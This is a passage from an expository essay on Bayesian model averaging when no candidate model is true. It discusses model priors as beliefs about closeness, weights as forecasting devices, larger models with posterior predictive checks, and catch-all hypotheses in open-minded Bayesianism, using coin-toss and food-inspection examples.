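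It is also unclear why anyone should act on the supposition. Suppose a coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, and the two candidate models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The odds are 1.5<sup>40</sup>, or about 11 million to one, in favour of the 0.6 model. Those odds would be right if one of the two models had to be true. But an analyst who doubts that either is true has no reason to forecast 0.6 for a coin that has landed heads 52 per cent of the time.

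In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) recommend giving odds between models instead of probabilities, because odds do not commit the analyst to having the true model on the list. Vassend replies that it is no clearer what odds of 5 to 1 mean when both models are false. Averaging the models also requires weights that sum to one, and rescaling the odds to get them brings back the assumption that one of the models is true.

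### Belief about which model is closest

With enough data, the posterior settles on the model closest to the truth, so the prior might express beliefs about which model that is. Some model on a finite list must be at least as close as the others, so these beliefs can sum to one even if every model is false. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, Vassend (2016) argues that Bayesian probability can accommodate the idea that one false model is closer to the truth than another, but fits badly with the idea that a model is "approximately true" in an absolute sense.

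"Closest" requires a measure of distance, and the choice of measure changes the prior. Vassend considers straight lines that relate a storm's wind speed to its air pressure, when the analyst knows that the true curve is fairly flat but not a line. An engineer designing a wind-resistant building cares about a line's largest error. Some steep lines cannot be the closest by that measure, so they get a prior of zero. If closeness instead meant the smallest gap between the line and the curve, any line that crossed the curve would be perfectly close, and steep lines would deserve more prior probability because they are more likely to cross it. Vassend concludes that a rational prior over false models depends partly on the analyst's goals, although Bayesians usually keep goals separate from beliefs.

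The likelihood causes a deeper problem. The hypothesis "the 0.6 model is closer" gives no definite probability to any sequence of tosses, since the true chance of heads might be 0.51 or 0.95. Vassend raises this objection to using "this is the best model" as a hypothesis in Bayes' rule, and responds by treating the probability as an attitude to the model itself. But the probability that a model is closer can still differ from its BMA weight. Suppose the analyst thinks every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The prior probability that the 0.6 model is closer than the 0.4 model is then one half, the same as under an equal model prior. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability that it is closer is about 0.90, whereas BMA gives it a weight above 0.9999999.

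With the three coins and only eight tosses, the gap is smaller, since the 0.8 coin has a 0.64 probability of being the closest and a posterior weight of 0.73. This reading therefore works for the model prior but not for BMA's posterior weights. Vassend mentions that the new interpretations may justify a way of updating other than Bayes' rule. In the 520-heads example, Huggins and Miller's bagged posterior, with resamples as large as the dataset, gives the 0.6 model a weight of about 0.90, almost exactly the probability that it is closer.

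### A device for weighting forecasts

Another answer is that a model's probability need not express belief in the model. Le and Clarke find the status of the prior unclear when no candidate is true. They describe the weights as a "pseudo-belief", the weight an analyst would put on each model if they treated using it as an action for predicting the data. Steel quotes a similar view from Wright (2008), that an econometrician who rejects subjective probability can still use BMA as a pragmatic forecasting device.

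Gelman's blog post *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* includes an exchange in which the astrophysicist David Hogg defends averaging along these lines. Hogg agrees that no model is true, but he argues that Bayesian averaging gives the best possible result if a scientist's job is to explain data or encode them compactly.

The guarantee on BMA's total log loss partly supports him, but it holds only relative to the committee's members. In the example with 520 heads, the 0.6 model needs about 1,018 bits to encode the tosses and BMA needs 1,019. An equal mix of the two models needs only 1,000, the same as writing each toss as a 0 or a 1. Gelman and Shalizi add that such guarantees concern data already seen and give no information about future cases. In his reply to Hogg, Gelman accepted that averaging sometimes works, but objected that the weights depend on parameter priors that hardly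 affect the estimates within each model. Hogg agreed, and said this was partly why he compared models by leave-one-out cross-validation.

If the weights are only a device, there is no special reason to set them by Bayes' rule, and an analyst can instead choose weights that score well on prediction. There is still a good case for averaging models rather than selecting one, because, as Steel points out, selection ignores aspects of reality that the other models capture. Gelman and Shalizi reject most of the philosophy behind model probabilities, but accept that these probabilities can be useful for prediction as long as nobody takes them too seriously.

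### A larger model and checks of fit

Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to build a larger model that includes two competing models as special cases, instead of putting 40 per cent of their belief in one and 60 per cent in the other. For example, political scientists have compared a theory that people vote for the party nearest their own views with a theory that they prefer a more extreme party on their side. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which voters care about both how near a party is and how extreme it is. For the coin, the larger model allows any chance of heads, and after 520 heads in 1,000 tosses it forecasts a 0.52 chance of heads on the next toss.

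Their own study of American voters illustrates their method. They began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The larger model failed too after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that a model was true.

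Such decisions rely on the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits a model, simulates many new datasets from it and looks for ways in which the real data differ from the simulated ones. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times, BMA over the three coins gives the fair coin a weight of 0.98 and doesn't reveal a problem. For a posterior predictive check, the analyst fits the bent-coin model and counts the switches between heads and tails. The real data have one switch. The simulated datasets have about nine on average, and only about one in 1,900 has one or fewer. The check shows that something is wrong with the assumption of independent tosses, without requiring a replacement model.

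The larger model is still false, so it is still unclear what a probability over its parameter values means. Gelman and Shalizi accept this and treat the prior as a testable assumption that stabilizes the estimates. Gelman and Yao (2020) take the same view in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, but acknowledge that Bayesian inference is coherent only given the assumed model, so an analyst who checks and revises that model loses the coherence. The psychologist John Kruschke, in a comment on Gelman and Shalizi, argues that model checks can and should be Bayesian too.

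Expansion also has practical limits. Gelman and Shalizi concede that a model covering everything compatible with prior knowledge would be too unwieldy to use or interpret. In a blog post, *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman writes that a continuous supermodel is the right approach, though he doesn't usually build one, and that averaging can do better than the larger model if the analyst has to use uninformative parameter priors. Some alternatives have no intermediate cases. If we know a box holds only three kinds of coin, a model that allows every chance of heads discards that knowledge.

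### Reserving probability for "none of these"

An analyst can also admit that the list may be incomplete by reserving some prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these models". The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the idea in 1970. In 1992 John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking its prior from the reserve. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016).

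Let $\tau$ be the reserve and $\pi_k$ the prior that model $k$ would have if the list were complete. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{(1-\tau)\,\pi_k\,p(y\mid M_k)}{(1-\tau)\sum_j\pi_j\,p(y\mid M_j)+\tau\,x(y)},$$

where $x(y)$ is the probability of the data under "none of these". Nobody can calculate $x(y)$, because the catch-all contains every model that nobody has listed. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both $\tau$ and $x(y)$ without numerical values. The ratio of two named models' probabilities can still be calculated, since the unknown terms cancel, but the probability of any one model cannot.

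In the three-coin example, suppose the reserve is 0.1 and each coin gets 0.3. After six heads in eight tosses, $x(y)$ could be anywhere from 0, if the unlisted models rule the sequence out, to 1, if they make it certain. The reserve's posterior weight could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.96. The unlisted models' forecast is unknown too, so the probability of heads on the next toss could be anything from 0.03 to 0.99.

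One repair is to use a specific model in place of the catch-all, such as the bent-coin model with its flat prior, which gives the eight tosses a probability of 1/252. The stand-in's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.084, and the committee's forecast hardly changes, from 0.717 to 0.716. The stand-in is more useful if the coin really lands heads nine times in ten. After 180 heads in 200 tosses, it has about 96 per cent of the weight and the committee forecasts 0.89, which is higher than the three coins alone could ever produce.

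But the stand-in is just a fourth model, and the longer list can be incomplete too. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, in a similar example, that the catch-all includes more than coins with a fixed bias, because the tosses might not be independent. With ten heads followed by ten tails, the stand-in's weight falls only from 0.10 to 0.08, although the data count heavily against every model on the list, including the stand-in, so a committee with a stand-in still needs checks of fit.

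The catch-all is more useful for adding new models. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who expects 1 per cent of dishes to test positive for salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. With equal priors, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positives are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. Having seen the results, she gives this hypothesis a prior from the probability reserved for the catch-all and keeps the ratio between the two old hypotheses unchanged. If all three have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

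Earman worried that later theories would have to share an ever smaller reserve. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the reserve a number, and accept that the resulting beliefs are conditional on the current list of hypotheses. Their method also allows hypotheses tailored to the old data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their original proposal loses the usual guarantee that the posterior forecasts converge on those of the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of that guarantee. In this version, a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting past data better than the analyst's own forecasts did. The inspector would therefore have to order and test more food, and each further positive test would multiply the odds of contaminated strips against a careless kitchen by five.
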